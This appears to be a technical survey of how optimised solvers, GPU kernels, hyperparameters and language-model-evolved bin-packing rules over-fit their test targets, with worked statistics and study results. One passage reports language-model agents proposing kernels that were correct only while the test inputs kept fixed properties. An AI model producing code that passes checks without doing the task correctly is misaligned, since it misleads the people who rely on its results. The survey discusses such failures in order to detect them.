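# Testing optimised solutions on several devices or problem families to detect over-specialisation

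## What it means for a solution to fit its test target too closely

Automatic optimisation uses one program to improve another. Engineers use it to tune the many parameters of a solver (a program for hard combinatorial problems such as scheduling), to find better heuristics (rules of thumb that give good answers quickly), and to speed up the code behind AI systems. In each case the search uses a measured score to guide it, so it tends to return a solution that does well on the machine and problems used for scoring but may do much worse on others. A solution is over-specialised if its gain shrinks, vanishes or becomes a loss on other machines or problems where it is meant to work. A common safeguard is to score the solution under several conditions and withhold some of them from the search.

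### The search loop and its vocabulary

Most of these systems repeatedly propose a candidate, measure it, and keep it if it beats the best so far. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter, 2017) describes this loop for solvers. A tuning program picks a parameter setting and a problem, runs the solver under a time limit, records its performance, and returns the best setting found when the budget runs out. Language models have widened the range of candidates a search can propose. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the two systems *Janus* (2026) takes as its model, a language model writes whole programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the successes and failures inform the next proposals. The optimised solution is whatever the loop returns, whether a program, heuristic, algorithm or parameter setting.

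A target is one condition under which a solution is scored, such as a device, an input configuration or an instance family. An instance family is the set of problem instances that one generator produces. In a search for a rule that packs items into boxes, an instance is one list of items, and a family might be all the generator's lists of 500 items with sizes spread evenly between 1 and 100. For a kernel, a small program that runs one operation in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU), the target might be an Nvidia A100 or an input shape such as two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. If the search for a kernel uses scores only from the A100, the A100 is a seen target and an AMD MI250 is an unseen one. A solution is called a specialist if it performs strongly on few targets and a generalist if it performs acceptably on many.

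Speed scores usually compare a solution with a reference implementation, called the baseline. The speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the solution's. If the baseline takes 12 milliseconds, a kernel that takes 8 has a speedup of 1.5, and one that takes 15 has a speedup of 0.8, which is a slowdown.

### Why a good score can mislead

A score can overstate how good a solution is because the measurement is noisy, because the performance is real but specific to the target, or because the code is wrong outside the tested conditions. Each problem needs a different remedy.

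Timings vary even when the program doesn't change. Chun (2026), in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, used language-model agents to speed up three kernels for a new AI accelerator on a shared server. Re-runs of the same program, minutes apart, differed by a median of 0.5% on one kernel, 0.8% on another and 8.5% on the last. Typical single changes to one of the kernels gained only 1.5 to 3%, too little to distinguish from 8.5% noise in a single timing. To detect such small gains, the loop later compared each candidate with the current best up to 11 times, in alternating order, and accepted it only if the average gain reached 1.64 standard errors. Chun calculates that a single test would still pass a candidate with no real gain about 7 to 9% of the time. *OptiML* (2026) takes a simpler approach, using warm-up runs, the median of several timings, and a minimum size for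 an improvement to count.

Repeating a test on one target does not show whether the result holds on others. In *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning*, Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica (2025) tuned a kernel for attention, the central operation of a language model, on two GPUs, an A100 and an MI250. The tuning adjusts settings such as the block size, which is the number of array elements that each parallel copy of the program handles. They then ran each GPU's best settings on the other GPU. Although the original timings were correct, performance fell by at least 20% and in some cases by an order of magnitude, and some settings did not work on the other GPU at all.

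Liu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *On Performance Estimation in Automatic Algorithm Configuration*, put this distinction into a formula. Spread N runs of one setting evenly over K instances. The variance of the average score is then

σ²(within) / N + σ²(across) / K

where σ²(within) is the variance between repeated runs on one instance and σ²(across) is the variance of the setting's true performance between instances. More runs shrink only the within-instance term. Suppose both standard deviations are 10%. A hundred runs on a single instance leave an error of about 10%, while one run on each of 100 instances leaves about 1.4%, for the same number of runs.

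An experimenter can also accidentally turn noise into a peculiarity of the test by fixing the random seeds, the numbers that start a random-number generator. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned Saps, a solver that makes random choices, on one problem with one, 10 or 100 fixed seeds. Tuning with one seed gave the best score on that seed, but the advantage did not carry over to 1,000 fresh seeds. Rerunning the solver with the same seed would not have revealed the problem, because it would have reproduced the score exactly.

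Incorrect code is a separate problem, because its speed is irrelevant. In 2012 Eggensperger and colleagues tuned Glucose, a solver that decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. They quickly found a setting that seemed to beat every known result on a set of industrial problems, but it had triggered a bug that made Glucose declare some satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable. A search for speed tends to find such bugs, because a wrong answer often takes less time than a right one. Chun's agents proposed kernels that were correct only while the test inputs kept certain fixed properties. The remedy is to check the answers independently on fresh inputs. Timing on a second device helps only if someone checks the answers there too.

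### How large the selection effect is

Suppose a search produces 100 candidate programs that are equally fast on average over all devices. On any one device, each candidate runs faster or slower than that average. These deviations are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10%. Timing is perfect, so none of the deviation is measurement noise. The search measures all 100 candidates on one device and keeps the fastest.

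The winner's apparent advantage follows from the mean of the largest of n draws:

E(n) = ∫ v · n · F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(v) dv

where f is the density of a single draw and F its cumulative distribution. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives this formula. For standard normal draws E(n) is 0.85 with three candidates, 1.54 with ten and about 2.5 with a hundred. So the best of the 100 programs looks 25% faster than average. On the test device it really is 25% faster. On another device with independent deviations its expected advantage is zero. A search ten times as long would raise the apparent gain to about 32% and leave the expected gain elsewhere at zero. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name in their study of business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint.

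If the search instead ranks candidates by their mean over four independent devices, the standard deviation of that mean is 10% divided by √4, or 5%, and the winner's apparent gain drops to 12.5%. The apparent gain drops less if the devices resemble one another. The expected gain on a fifth device is still zero, because in this example no candidate is better than another in general.

Real candidates differ in general quality, so testing on more targets improves the choice of candidate as well as the estimate of its performance. If general quality varies with standard deviation s, target-specific performance varies with standard deviation e, and the search averages over k targets, the share of the winner's apparent gain that carries over to a new target is s² / (s² + e²/k). With s at 5% and e still at 10%, the expected results for 100 candidates are as follows.

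| General quality of candidates | Targets averaged | Winner's apparent gain | Expected gain on a new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| All equal | 4 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Standard deviation 5% | 1 | 28% | 5.6% |
| Standard deviation 5% | 4 | 17.7% | 8.9% |

The weakest assumption here is that the candidates are independent. A loop often produces many rewrites of one program, which speed up and slow down together. This correlation reduces the overstatement. If all candidates deviated by the same amount, picking the best would add no bias.

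*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the same kind of shrinkage formula to language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. When the loop used 16 questions, its final score exceeded the accuracy on 600 withheld questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The candidates were instructions rather than programs, so the exact figures may not transfer to kernels or solvers.

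### The no-free-lunch theorem

A well-known theorem seems to make the search for generalists hopeless. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set X of possible solutions and a finite set Y of costs. A problem is any function f that assigns a cost to every element of X. A search algorithm is any rule that chooses the next untried element on the basis of those already tried. Let d be the ordered list of costs that an algorithm has found after m distinct evaluations. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

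Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible function f. Averaged over all problems with equal weight, all search algorithms perform alike, by any measure that depends only on the costs found. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must lose to it on the rest.

For example, suppose there are three settings, each either fast or slow. That gives eight possible problems, one for each combination. If a search finds that the first setting is fast, four problems remain. Each untried setting is fast in two of them and slow in the other two, so the first result doesn't help decide which setting to try next.

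Real problems do not look like this. Neighbouring block sizes, for instance, often give similar speeds. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, start from a sharper version of the theorem, in which the equality holds for a set of problems if and only if every shuffling of the costs among the solutions yields another problem in the set. Sets with this property are extremely rare. For functions from three bits to one bit, their counting formula gives 511 such sets out of roughly 10⁷⁷. They also prove that limiting how sharply cost can change between neighbours is enough to rule out this property, provided the limit is tighter than the full range of costs.

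The theorem also does not cover running time. Wolpert and Macready count evaluations rather than wall-clock time, so their result allows one kernel to be faster than another on every GPU. In *A Few Fit Most*, Hochgraf and Pai (2025) found that a single matrix-multiplication kernel rarely stays close to the best possible speed on all devices, but a program containing a few variants often came within 10% of the theoretical maximum. The program also matched device-by-device tuning on GPUs that were not used to build it, which is direct evidence that a small set of kernels can generalise well.

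Wolpert (2020), in *What Is Important about the No Free Lunch Theorems?*, stresses that the non-uniform distribution of real problems is not in itself a reason to prefer any particular algorithm. Similarly, averaged over all possible problems, picking the candidate that does worst on withheld data works as well as picking the one that does best. Testing on unseen targets therefore assumes, usually reasonably, that they have something in common with the targets that will matter later.

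### Steering, choosing and reporting

Developers can use several test targets at three stages. During the search, they can run every candidate on all the targets and keep the one with the best mean or other combined score. After the search, they can use the targets to choose between a handful of finalists. Once they have chosen a solution, they can test it on the targets and report the result.

A target already used to search for solutions or choose between them cannot give an unbiased final figure. Suppose five equally good finalists run on a fresh GPU, again with deviations of 10%. The best will look about 11.6% faster than average, an advantage as illusory as the earlier 25%. Eggensperger and colleagues therefore recommend choosing between the results of several tuning runs on the training instances, then running only the chosen one on the test instances. They also describe a scheme by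 Styles and Hoos that uses easy instances for the search, harder ones for the choice, and a separate test set for the final figure.

Using more questions to steer the optimisation may or may not produce a better solution. In Hu and Tang's experiments, going from 16 to 256 questions raised a small model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points on a question-classification task, but made no detectable difference on school mathematics problems. Withholding questions for reporting does not change the solution, but it corrects the reported gain. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used removed the average bias from that gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. This scoring took about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget.

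### When specialisation is a fault

Every tuned solution is specialised to something, and whether that matters depends on where people will use it. *Towards a Benchmarking Suite for Kernel Tuners* (2023) notes that the numerical libraries ATLAS and FFTW tune themselves to the machine they run on, and nobody considers this a flaw. Ringlein and colleagues recommend the same approach for attention kernels. Their kernel transferred badly with fixed settings, but when they retuned it on each GPU, it ran at 0.78 to 2.3 times the speed of the leading hand-optimised library. The tuning took up to 24 hours per platform.

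A kernel that runs slowly on an MI250 doesn't matter to a company that owns only A100s, but it is a defect in a public library that ships one fixed setting to every user. The intended range of use therefore has to be defined first, because it determines which losses count. That range is usually wider than the test, even when the solution is deliberately specialised. The company with only A100s, for example, will still receive input shapes that the search never timed. A checklist for kernel-writing agents in *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) includes whether a result holds on the shapes that occur in production or only on the square and power-of-two sizes used for tuning.

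## Solver settings tuned on one family of problems

Engineers often specialise solvers on purpose, for example to verify one company's chip designs. Researchers on automatic algorithm configuration, the search for good solver settings, were among the first to study systematically how well the resulting gains carry over to other problems. They call it over-tuning when a setting does well on the training problems but not on others. Eggensperger and colleagues cite work on over-tuning going back to 2004.

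### How a configurator searches

Many of these experiments use SAT solvers such as Glucose, which work on logical formulas. The solvers' parameters control choices such as which variable to try next and when to restart. Even a solver with few parameters has a huge number of combinations of settings. Spear has 26 parameters, and about 8 × 10¹⁷ combinations remained after researchers limited each numerical parameter to a handful of values.

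Let Θ be the set of possible settings, Π the set of training instances, and c(θ, π) the cost of running setting θ on instance π. The task is to find the setting θ that minimises

Σ c(θ, π), summed over all π in Π

Tuning usually minimises running time, with a penalty for unsolved instances. Under the common PAR10 rule, an instance the solver fails to solve within the time limit counts as ten times the limit.

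A program that carries out this search is called a configurator. *ParamILS* (Hutter, Hoos and colleagues, 2009) describes one that automates manual tuning. ParamILS starts from the default setting or one of ten random settings, whichever is best. It changes one parameter at a time, keeps any change that improves performance, and stops when no single change helps. It then makes three random changes and searches again from there. SMAC, a later configurator, chooses which settings to try using a statistical model that predicts their performance. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes SMAC as still widely seen as the best in practice, and presents a method with theoretical guarantees that roughly matches it.

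A configurator also needs a rule for how many instances to use when comparing two settings. Hutter, Hoos and their co-authors tried one, ten and 100 runs per setting. With a single run, ParamILS moved away from the default quickly, but the settings it found generalised badly. On a set of graph-colouring problems, it returned a setting for the solver Saps that was slower than the default on test instances. With 100 runs, it searched slowly but eventually found settings that also worked on the test instances. A variant that starts with few runs and adds more for promising settings was fast and reliable on these problems, cutting Saps's penalised average time from 20.4 seconds to 0.3.

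### The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge

The main SAT competition runs each solver with one default setting on every instance in a track. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues, 2015) reports on two contests, held in 2013 and 2014, that instead tuned each solver separately for each instance family. The 2014 contest had ten solvers and twelve families. For each solver and family, the organisers ran up to five versions of three configurators, each for two days on four processor cores. They then ran only the setting with the best training score on the test instances, with a limit of 300 seconds per instance. The tuning took about 2,880 processor-days in total.

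These results from 2014 show the range of outcomes:

| Solver | Instance family | Test instances | Unsolved with default | Unsolved after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbSAT | Random formulas (5sat500) | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Clasp | Rook-placement puzzles (N-Rooks) | 351 | 81 | 0 |
| Clasp | Graph isomorphism | 351 | 43 | 9 |
| Lingeling | Generated circuits (Circuit Fuzz) | 302 | 30 | 18 |
| Lingeling | IBM hardware verification | 302 | 69 | 69 |
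| Clasp | Low-autocorrelation sequences (LABS) | 351 | 87 | 93 |
| CSCCSat2014 | Random formulas (7sat90) | 250 | 3 | 6 |

The organisers report a 1,500-fold speedup for ProbSAT in the first row, the largest in either contest. This figure depends on the penalty, which counted each unsolved instance as 3,000 seconds. The tuned solver averaged just under 2 seconds. The default needed more than 300 seconds on every instance, so without the penalty the speedup is still at least 150-fold.

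Hutter and colleagues offer two reasons for such large gains. No single approach is best for every kind of instance, and developers choose defaults that work acceptably across many families. A tuned setting can exploit the peculiarities of one family because it only has to work well on other instances of that family. Lingeling's results fit this explanation. Tuning gained almost nothing on the IBM set, which closely resembles the hardware verification problems its developer had used to choose the defaults.

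Tuning also changed which solver was best. Clasp won the 2014 track for crafted problems, but it would have placed fifth of six with its default settings. A user with one application could therefore choose the wrong solver by relying on a ranking of solvers run with default settings.

The contest scores measure the benefit of specialising but not any loss on other families, since each tuned setting ran only on its own family. An earlier experiment with Spear, which Hutter and colleagues review in the ParamILS paper, compares a generalist setting with two specialists. The researchers first tuned Spear on a broad collection of industrial formulas from past competitions. This made it 20 times faster than the default on a set of software verification problems and 1.3 times faster on a set of hardware verification problems. Tuning separately on each set made it more than 500 times faster than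 the default on the software problems and 4.5 times faster on the hardware problems. The specialists were therefore about 25 times faster than the generalist on the software problems and about 3.5 times faster on the hardware problems.

### Where tuned settings failed

SMAC made Lingeling faster on the training instances of a benchmark that Eggensperger and colleagues rebuilt from a 2015 study, but the improvement did not carry over to the test instances. Among the settings that SMAC returned, the rank correlation between training and test scores was only 0.15, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The benchmark mixed many kinds of industrial formulas. In the original split, the test set held the formulas that reference solvers could not finish in time, and the training set held the rest. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the mixed content from that of the split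 by difficulty.

Clasp's failure on LABS is more surprising, because all the instances came from one family. After the contest, the organisers ran SMAC 32 times for ten days each. Unsolved training instances fell from 86 to 83, but unsolved test instances rose from 87 to 88. To find out why, they scored 100 random Clasp settings on both sets. Across all 100, training and test scores had a rank correlation of 0.98, almost the same as the 0.99 on N-Rooks, where tuning had worked perfectly. Among the best fifth, however, the correlation was 0.49 on LABS and 0.98 on N-Rooks. Bad settings are slow on both sets, which keeps the overall correlation high, but a configurator has to choose between good ones. The default was also hard to beat on LABS, where none of the 100 random settings outperformed it, compared with about 20 on N-Rooks.

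A setting can also be over-tuned to the time limit. The ParamILS researchers tuned CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, on problems from a study of RNA folding energies, stopping each run after 300 seconds. On new instances with the same limit, the best setting cut the penalised average time from 969 seconds to 525, but its good performance did not carry over when they allowed 3,600 seconds per instance. A 300-second limit hides such a weakness because a run that would need 310 seconds gets the same score as one that would need ten hours.

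This failure seems to be uncommon. The ParamILS paper reports that it appeared in none of the other experiments, and the challenge organisers found little sign of it when they reran the 2014 industrial track with a limit of 5,000 seconds. All six solvers still left fewer instances unsolved with tuned settings than with default ones, although the margins were small for some. Lingeling went from 82 unsolved to 78, and Clasp from 104 to 90.

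Solver settings can also be over-specialised to the computer they were tuned on. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned three SAT solvers for the Circuit Fuzz family, once on Amazon's cloud and once on a university cluster. A variant of the solver MiniSat came first in the cloud, and Clasp came first on the cluster. When they moved the cloud-tuned settings to the cluster, the MiniSat variant dropped from first to last. They could not afford to repeat the cloud tuning, so the exact scores are uncertain.

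### Representative and homogeneous instances

Eggensperger and colleagues advise users to train on instances that represent the ones they will later need to solve, drawn from a similar application and covering a range of difficulty. The default setting should solve at least roughly three-quarters of the training instances within the time limit, because instances that no setting solves give the configurator no information. But they warn that removing hard instances can bias the set towards easy ones.

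They also recommend a homogeneous set, in which settings that do well on some instances tend to do well on the rest. Fifty training instances may be enough for such a set, but they recommend at least 300, and preferably more than 1,000, for a fairly heterogeneous one.

Identifying the better of two settings takes more instances when the set is heterogeneous, because the difference in speed varies more between instances. Suppose setting A is 10% faster than setting B on average. In a homogeneous set, A's advantage might have a standard deviation of 20% between instances. Fifty instances then give its average with a standard error of about 3%, enough to identify the better setting. In a heterogeneous set, where A is much faster on some instances and much slower on others, the standard deviation might be 100%. The standard error with 50 instances is then about 14%, larger than the advantage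 itself, and reducing it to about 3% takes 1,000 instances.

Tuning on more instances helps the configurator find the setting that works best on average, but that setting may still perform poorly on many instances. For heterogeneous sets, Eggensperger and colleagues therefore suggest a portfolio, which keeps several settings or solvers and chooses among them for each instance.

Tuning is easier when the instances are similar, but a good test score then shows less. If the training and test instances come from the same generator, a good score shows only that the setting works on new instances from the family it was tuned on. Clasp's perfect score on 351 unseen N-Rooks instances is strong evidence that its tuned setting works on N-Rooks, but almost no evidence that it works on scheduling problems. Eggensperger and colleagues list it as a basic limitation of the method that a tuned setting is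 always specialised to the instances and cost measure that the configurator used.

### How often over-tuning happens

The failures above are individual cases, so they don't show how common over-tuning is. Recent large-scale measurements come from hyperparameter optimisation, which applies the same kind of search to the settings that control how a machine-learning model trains. The search compares settings by their error on validation data, and researchers then measure the chosen setting's error on separate test data.

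Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define overtuning by comparing the final setting with earlier ones. Let λ₁, …, λₜ be the settings that held the best validation score in turn. Then

overtuning = test(λₜ) − min test(λₛ), over all s ≤ t

relative overtuning = overtuning / (test(λ₁) − min test(λₛ))

where test(λ) is the error on new data. For example, if the first setting has a test error of 20%, a later one reaches 15% and the final one has 16%, overtuning is one percentage point and relative overtuning is 0.2. The search has thrown away a fifth of the improvement it had found. A value above 1 means that the final setting is worse than the first.

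Overtuning is zero if a search chooses the best setting it found, even when its reported score is overly optimistic. This measure therefore differs from the gap between validation and test error.

Schneider and colleagues applied the definition to data from seven earlier studies. They found no overtuning in about 60% of runs and relative overtuning above 1 in about 10%. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of all runs in which tuning improved test performance by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the ratio is unstable for such small improvements. One study showed almost no overtuning, but in two others it affected more than half the runs and was severe in more than 15%.

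In one study that systematically varied the conditions, increasing the data from 500 to 5,000 observations roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Replacing a single validation split with repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many splits, cut the odds by nearly 40%. Longer searches raised the odds at first, but the effect levelled off. SMAC overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when it did, the overtuning was about a quarter smaller. Withholding extra data to choose the final setting does not always help, because it leaves less for the search. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which withholding data made the chosen settings worse.

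Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested an extreme case by letting the search use the test data directly. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks and compared this procedure with ordinary tuning on validation data. Tuning on the test data inflated accuracy on every benchmark, but usually by less than the variation from other sources, such as how the data were split. Tuning every model this way barely changed their ranking. But each search tried only 30 settings, far fewer than a long automatic search would.

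The two studies suggest that over-tuning to a sample is usually mild, and that serious cases are a minority and become rarer with larger samples. They provide much less evidence about moving to a different target, because both drew their validation and test data from the same source. Such a move can hurt performance even when the new target closely resembles the old one. Fregonara and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks, using the original collection methods. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on one and by 11 to 14% on the other, largely because the new images differed from the old ones rather than because developers had over-tuned to the original test sets.

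## Packing rules evolved by language models and tested on twelve datasets

A search that uses a language model to write whole heuristics has many more ways to exploit the peculiarities of its training problems than a configurator, which can only adjust the parameters that a solver's developers provided. Online bin packing shows the effect clearly because simple rules from the 1970s are still strong baselines on many kinds of data.

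### Online bin packing and the Best-Fit rule

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time. A packing rule has to put each item into a bin of fixed capacity before the next one arrives, and cannot move it later. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. The Best-Fit rule puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it, and opens a new bin only if no open bin has room.

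Suppose each bin holds 10 units, and items of size 6, 5, 3, 4 and 2 arrive in that order. The table compares Best-Fit with an invented variant that avoids leaving exactly 1 unit free if another open bin has room for the item.

| Item | Best-Fit's choice | Space left | Variant's choice | Space left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Bin A | A 4 | Bin A | A 4 |
| 5 | Bin B | A 4, B 5 | Bin B | A 4, B 5 |
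| 3 | Bin A | A 1, B 5 | Bin B | A 4, B 2 |
| 4 | Bin B | A 1, B 1 | Bin A | A 0, B 2 |
| 2 | Bin C | A 1, B 1, C 8 | Bin B | A 0, B 0 |

The items add up to 20 units, so they need at least two bins. The variant uses two, but Best-Fit needs three because it leaves two gaps of 1 unit that no later item can fill. If the last two items have sizes 1 and 5 instead, Best-Fit fills two bins exactly and the variant needs three. The variant is specialised for lists with no items of size 1.

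Researchers usually score a rule by its excess bins, the percentage by which the number of bins it uses exceeds a lower bound, such as the total size of the items divided by the bin capacity. Best-Fit's excess is 50% on the first list but often a few percent on lists of thousands of items.

### How language models evolve a rule

FunSearch and EoH (Evolution of Heuristics) search for a scoring function. When an item arrives, a fixed program gives the function the item's size and the free space in each bin that can hold it. The function returns a score for each of these bins, and the program puts the item in the bin with the highest score. A function that returns the negative of the free space reproduces Best-Fit.

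FunSearch repeatedly proposes and scores programs, evolving only the function's code. EoH also stores a written description of the idea behind each function and evolves it together with the code. Some of EoH's prompts are for writing a function quite unlike its parents, while others are for adjusting a parent's constants or removing redundant parts.

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested five of the resulting rules. FunSearch had evolved two of them, FS1 and FS2, on lists with item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100. It evolved a third, FSW, on sizes from a Weibull distribution, a family of curves that resembles the data in many real scheduling problems. The EoH system evolved the other two, EoH and EoC, also on Weibull lists. A version of the system that evolved only code produced EoC.

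FS1 uses a list of thresholds to score each bin by the space that would remain free. A nearly exact fit scores 4 points, a gap of 6 or 7 units scores 1, a gap of 8 or 9 scores 0.9, and the largest gaps score 0.99. FS1 therefore favours tight fits, but ranks a large gap above one of 8 or 9 units. This makes sense for its training lists, where the smallest items have size 20 and could not fit in a gap of 9.

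### Results on familiar and unfamiliar data

On new lists from the distributions used in training, the evolved rules clearly beat Best-Fit. These are the excess bins on Weibull lists:

| Items per list | Best-Fit | FSW | EoH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.63% | 3.66% | 2.18% |
| 5,000 | 4.14% | 0.69% | 0.75% |
| 10,000 | 4.00% | 0.37% | 0.56% |

FS1 did similarly well on its own kind of data, with an excess of 2.47 to 5.3% against 4.94 to 6.06% for Best-Fit.

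Sim and colleagues then assembled 6,064 lists from 12 published datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million units. They left out datasets with the same distributions as the training data. They also ran five hand-designed rules: Best-Fit, First-Fit (the earliest opened bin with room), Next-Fit (only the newest bin stays open), Worst-Fit (the emptiest bin) and Almost Worst-Fit (the second emptiest).

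On this suite, FSW had an average excess of 113.21%, meaning it used more than twice the minimum number of bins, compared with 5.85% for Best-Fit. FSW came last on every dataset, even one made of Weibull lists with different parameters from its training data. Best-Fit had the lowest excess, or tied for it, on ten of the twelve datasets. EoC did best on the Weibull dataset and ranked fourth overall. FS2 did best on one dataset but ranked eighth overall, although the paper's conclusion ranks EoH eighth.

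The exception was FS1, which ranked second. It never won a dataset outright but stayed close to Best-Fit on most of them. Its code suggests why. When bins are large, most gaps exceed its last threshold, so most bins get the same score of 0.99. If ties go to the earliest bin, FS1 then acts like First-Fit, except that it still chooses a nearly exact fit when one exists. An evolved rule can therefore generalise if it falls back on sensible behaviour outside its training conditions.

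A change in list length or bin capacity can be enough to make a rule fail. In a separate experiment, reported in *EoH-S*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran published rules on Weibull lists of other lengths and bin capacities. With a capacity of 500, the FunSearch rule had an excess of 61.7% on lists of 1,000 items, 22.6% on 5,000 and 12.1% on 10,000. Best-Fit's excess never exceeded 1.3% on these lists. The FunSearch rule's excess roughly halved when the list doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 items, which would happen if the rule opened a fixed number of unnecessary bins. But length cannot fully explain FSW's failure, because the Weibull dataset on which it came last has a million items per list. The published EoH rule matched or beat Best-Fit on all the lists with capacity 500, but on lists of 200 to 500 items with capacity 100 its excess was 12.2%, about twice Best-Fit's 6.3%.

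### Retuning the constants

One possible cause is that the evolved rules have a sound structure but badly chosen constants. To test this, Sim and colleagues retuned the constants with the configurator irace, allowing 5,000 evaluations per rule. For EoC, which has only two constants, they tried every combination and found nothing better than the original. For the other four rules, the effect of retuning on average excess across the twelve datasets ranged from a 2.5% increase to a 0.9% decrease in relative terms, so FSW's excess remained above 110%.

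Each rule was tuned on five lists from the same distribution as its original training, so the experiment shows only that the constants already suited that distribution fairly well. It does not establish that the rules are so specialised that no amount of tuning can help, as Sim and colleagues suggest. Testing whether the constants could be retuned for a different distribution would require tuning them on lists from that distribution.

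The results for FS1 also look like over-tuning, or at least a failed search. On the longest lists from its own distribution, the retuned version had an excess of 5.16%, against 2.47% with the original constants and 4.94% for Best-Fit. FS1 has about 20 constants, and five lists are very few for choosing them.

### Mapping where each rule wins

Sim and colleagues also looked for the conditions that suit each rule. For a given rule, an evolutionary algorithm started with lists of random items and changed their order until that rule used fewer bins than any of the other nine. They collected 100 such lists for every rule except Next-Fit, for which they found none, giving 900 lists in total.

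They then applied instance space analysis, which describes each instance by numerical features and projects these onto a two-dimensional map. They treated each list as a time series, calculated 209 features and kept the ten most useful. On the map, the lists where evolved rules performed best were mostly separate from those where hand-designed rules did. The lists where the Weibull-trained rules performed best lay in a different area from those where FS1 and FS2 did. Each Weibull-trained rule also had its own area, while FS1 shared one with Best-Fit.

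Each rule was tested outside its own area, on the 800 lists evolved for other rules. FS2 came within 1% of the winning rule's bin count on 28% of these lists, the highest share of any rule. Best-Fit did so on 12%, and FSW never came within 5%.

FS2 thus ranked first here, after ranking eighth on the independent datasets, probably because the evolutionary algorithm changed only the order of the items. All 900 lists drew their item sizes from the range of 20 to 100, the same distribution that FunSearch had used to evolve FS2. A test with hundreds of deliberately difficult instances can therefore still cover only one instance family.

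On the independent datasets, FS2 was within 1% of the winner on 27% of the lists it did not win. This was almost the same share as before, but Best-Fit's share rose to 40%. FS2's low rank by average excess therefore seems to come from large losses on some of the remaining lists. An average gives such losses more weight than a count of near-wins does, so the ranking depends partly on the measure.

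*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, published in October 2025, found no earlier work that explained why evolved packing rules beat the classic ones. FS2's code offers at least one clue about why it fails. For an item of size i and a bin with free space b, its score is

1000 − b(b − i)

For the fullest bin with room, FS2 changes this to

[1000 − b(b − i)] · i − (b − i)⁴

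The fixed constant and the fourth power make FS2's choice depend on the units of measurement. For an item of size 30 and two bins with 40 and 60 units free, the fuller bin scores 8,000 and the other −800, so FS2 picks the fuller one, as Best-Fit would. Doubling every size leaves the packing problem unchanged, but the scores become −196,000 and −6,200, so FS2 picks the emptier bin.

This could explain part of FS2's record. The dataset it won has bin capacities of 100 to 150, while most of the others have capacities of 1,000 or more. Rescaling the sizes before calling the function would be a simple test.

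### When a specialist is worth having

Sim and colleagues conclude that most of the evolved rules do not generalise beyond their training distributions, which is well supported for the five rules they tested. They also advise users to weigh the gains of a specialist rule against the cost of finding it, an estimated $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch run. Whether the gains justify that cost depends on the application. A company whose lists each have 10,000 items and closely resemble FSW's training data would use about 3.5% fewer bins with FSW than with Best-Fit. It would need to notice if its data changed, because FSW could then use twice as many bins as necessary.

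Much of the later work has still aimed at gains on familiar distributions. *GigaEvo* (2025) reduced the excess on Weibull lists from FunSearch's 0.68% to 0.55%. *HiFo-Prompt* (2025) cites results across several list lengths and bin capacities as evidence of generalisation, but all the item sizes came from Weibull distributions, with five lists per combination. *X-evolve* (2025) chose its final rule on separate validation lists, which guards against over-tuning to the training lists but not against a change of distribution.

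Training a single rule on more varied data does not necessarily solve the problem. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection*, used EoH to evolve one general-purpose rule and tested it on 94,500 varied lists. The rule was not over-specialised, but its logic resembled Best-Fit's and it performed almost no better, with an excess of 10.93% against Best-Fit's 10.94%.

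Zhang and colleagues therefore built a system, InstSpecHH, that evolves many specialised rules and picks one for each list of items. They divided packing problems into 4,500 classes by combining five features: the number of items, the size distribution, the order of arrival, the bin capacity, and the average item size relative to capacity. They evolved a separate rule for each of 3,150 classes and withheld the other 1,350. For a list from a withheld class, the system finds the three most similar training classes, and a language model chooses one of their rules.

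The average excess on the withheld classes was 4.78%, compared with 10.85% for Best-Fit. A random choice among the three candidates gave 4.95%, so recognising roughly the right conditions was enough. Most of the gain came from lists whose items arrived from smallest to largest, where the system beat Best-Fit by 16.6 percentage points. These lists make up about a third of the classes, so the average gain on the rest must have been only about 1 point.

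When the first item arrives, a user does not know the list's length, order or size distribution, and would have to predict them from earlier lists or from knowledge of where the items come from.

### Sets of complementary rules

EoH-S, the system that Liu and colleagues developed, evolves a set of ten rules that make up for one another's weaknesses. For a set H and m training lists, it minimises

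F(H) = (1/m) · Σ min f(h, i), with the minimum over all rules h in H

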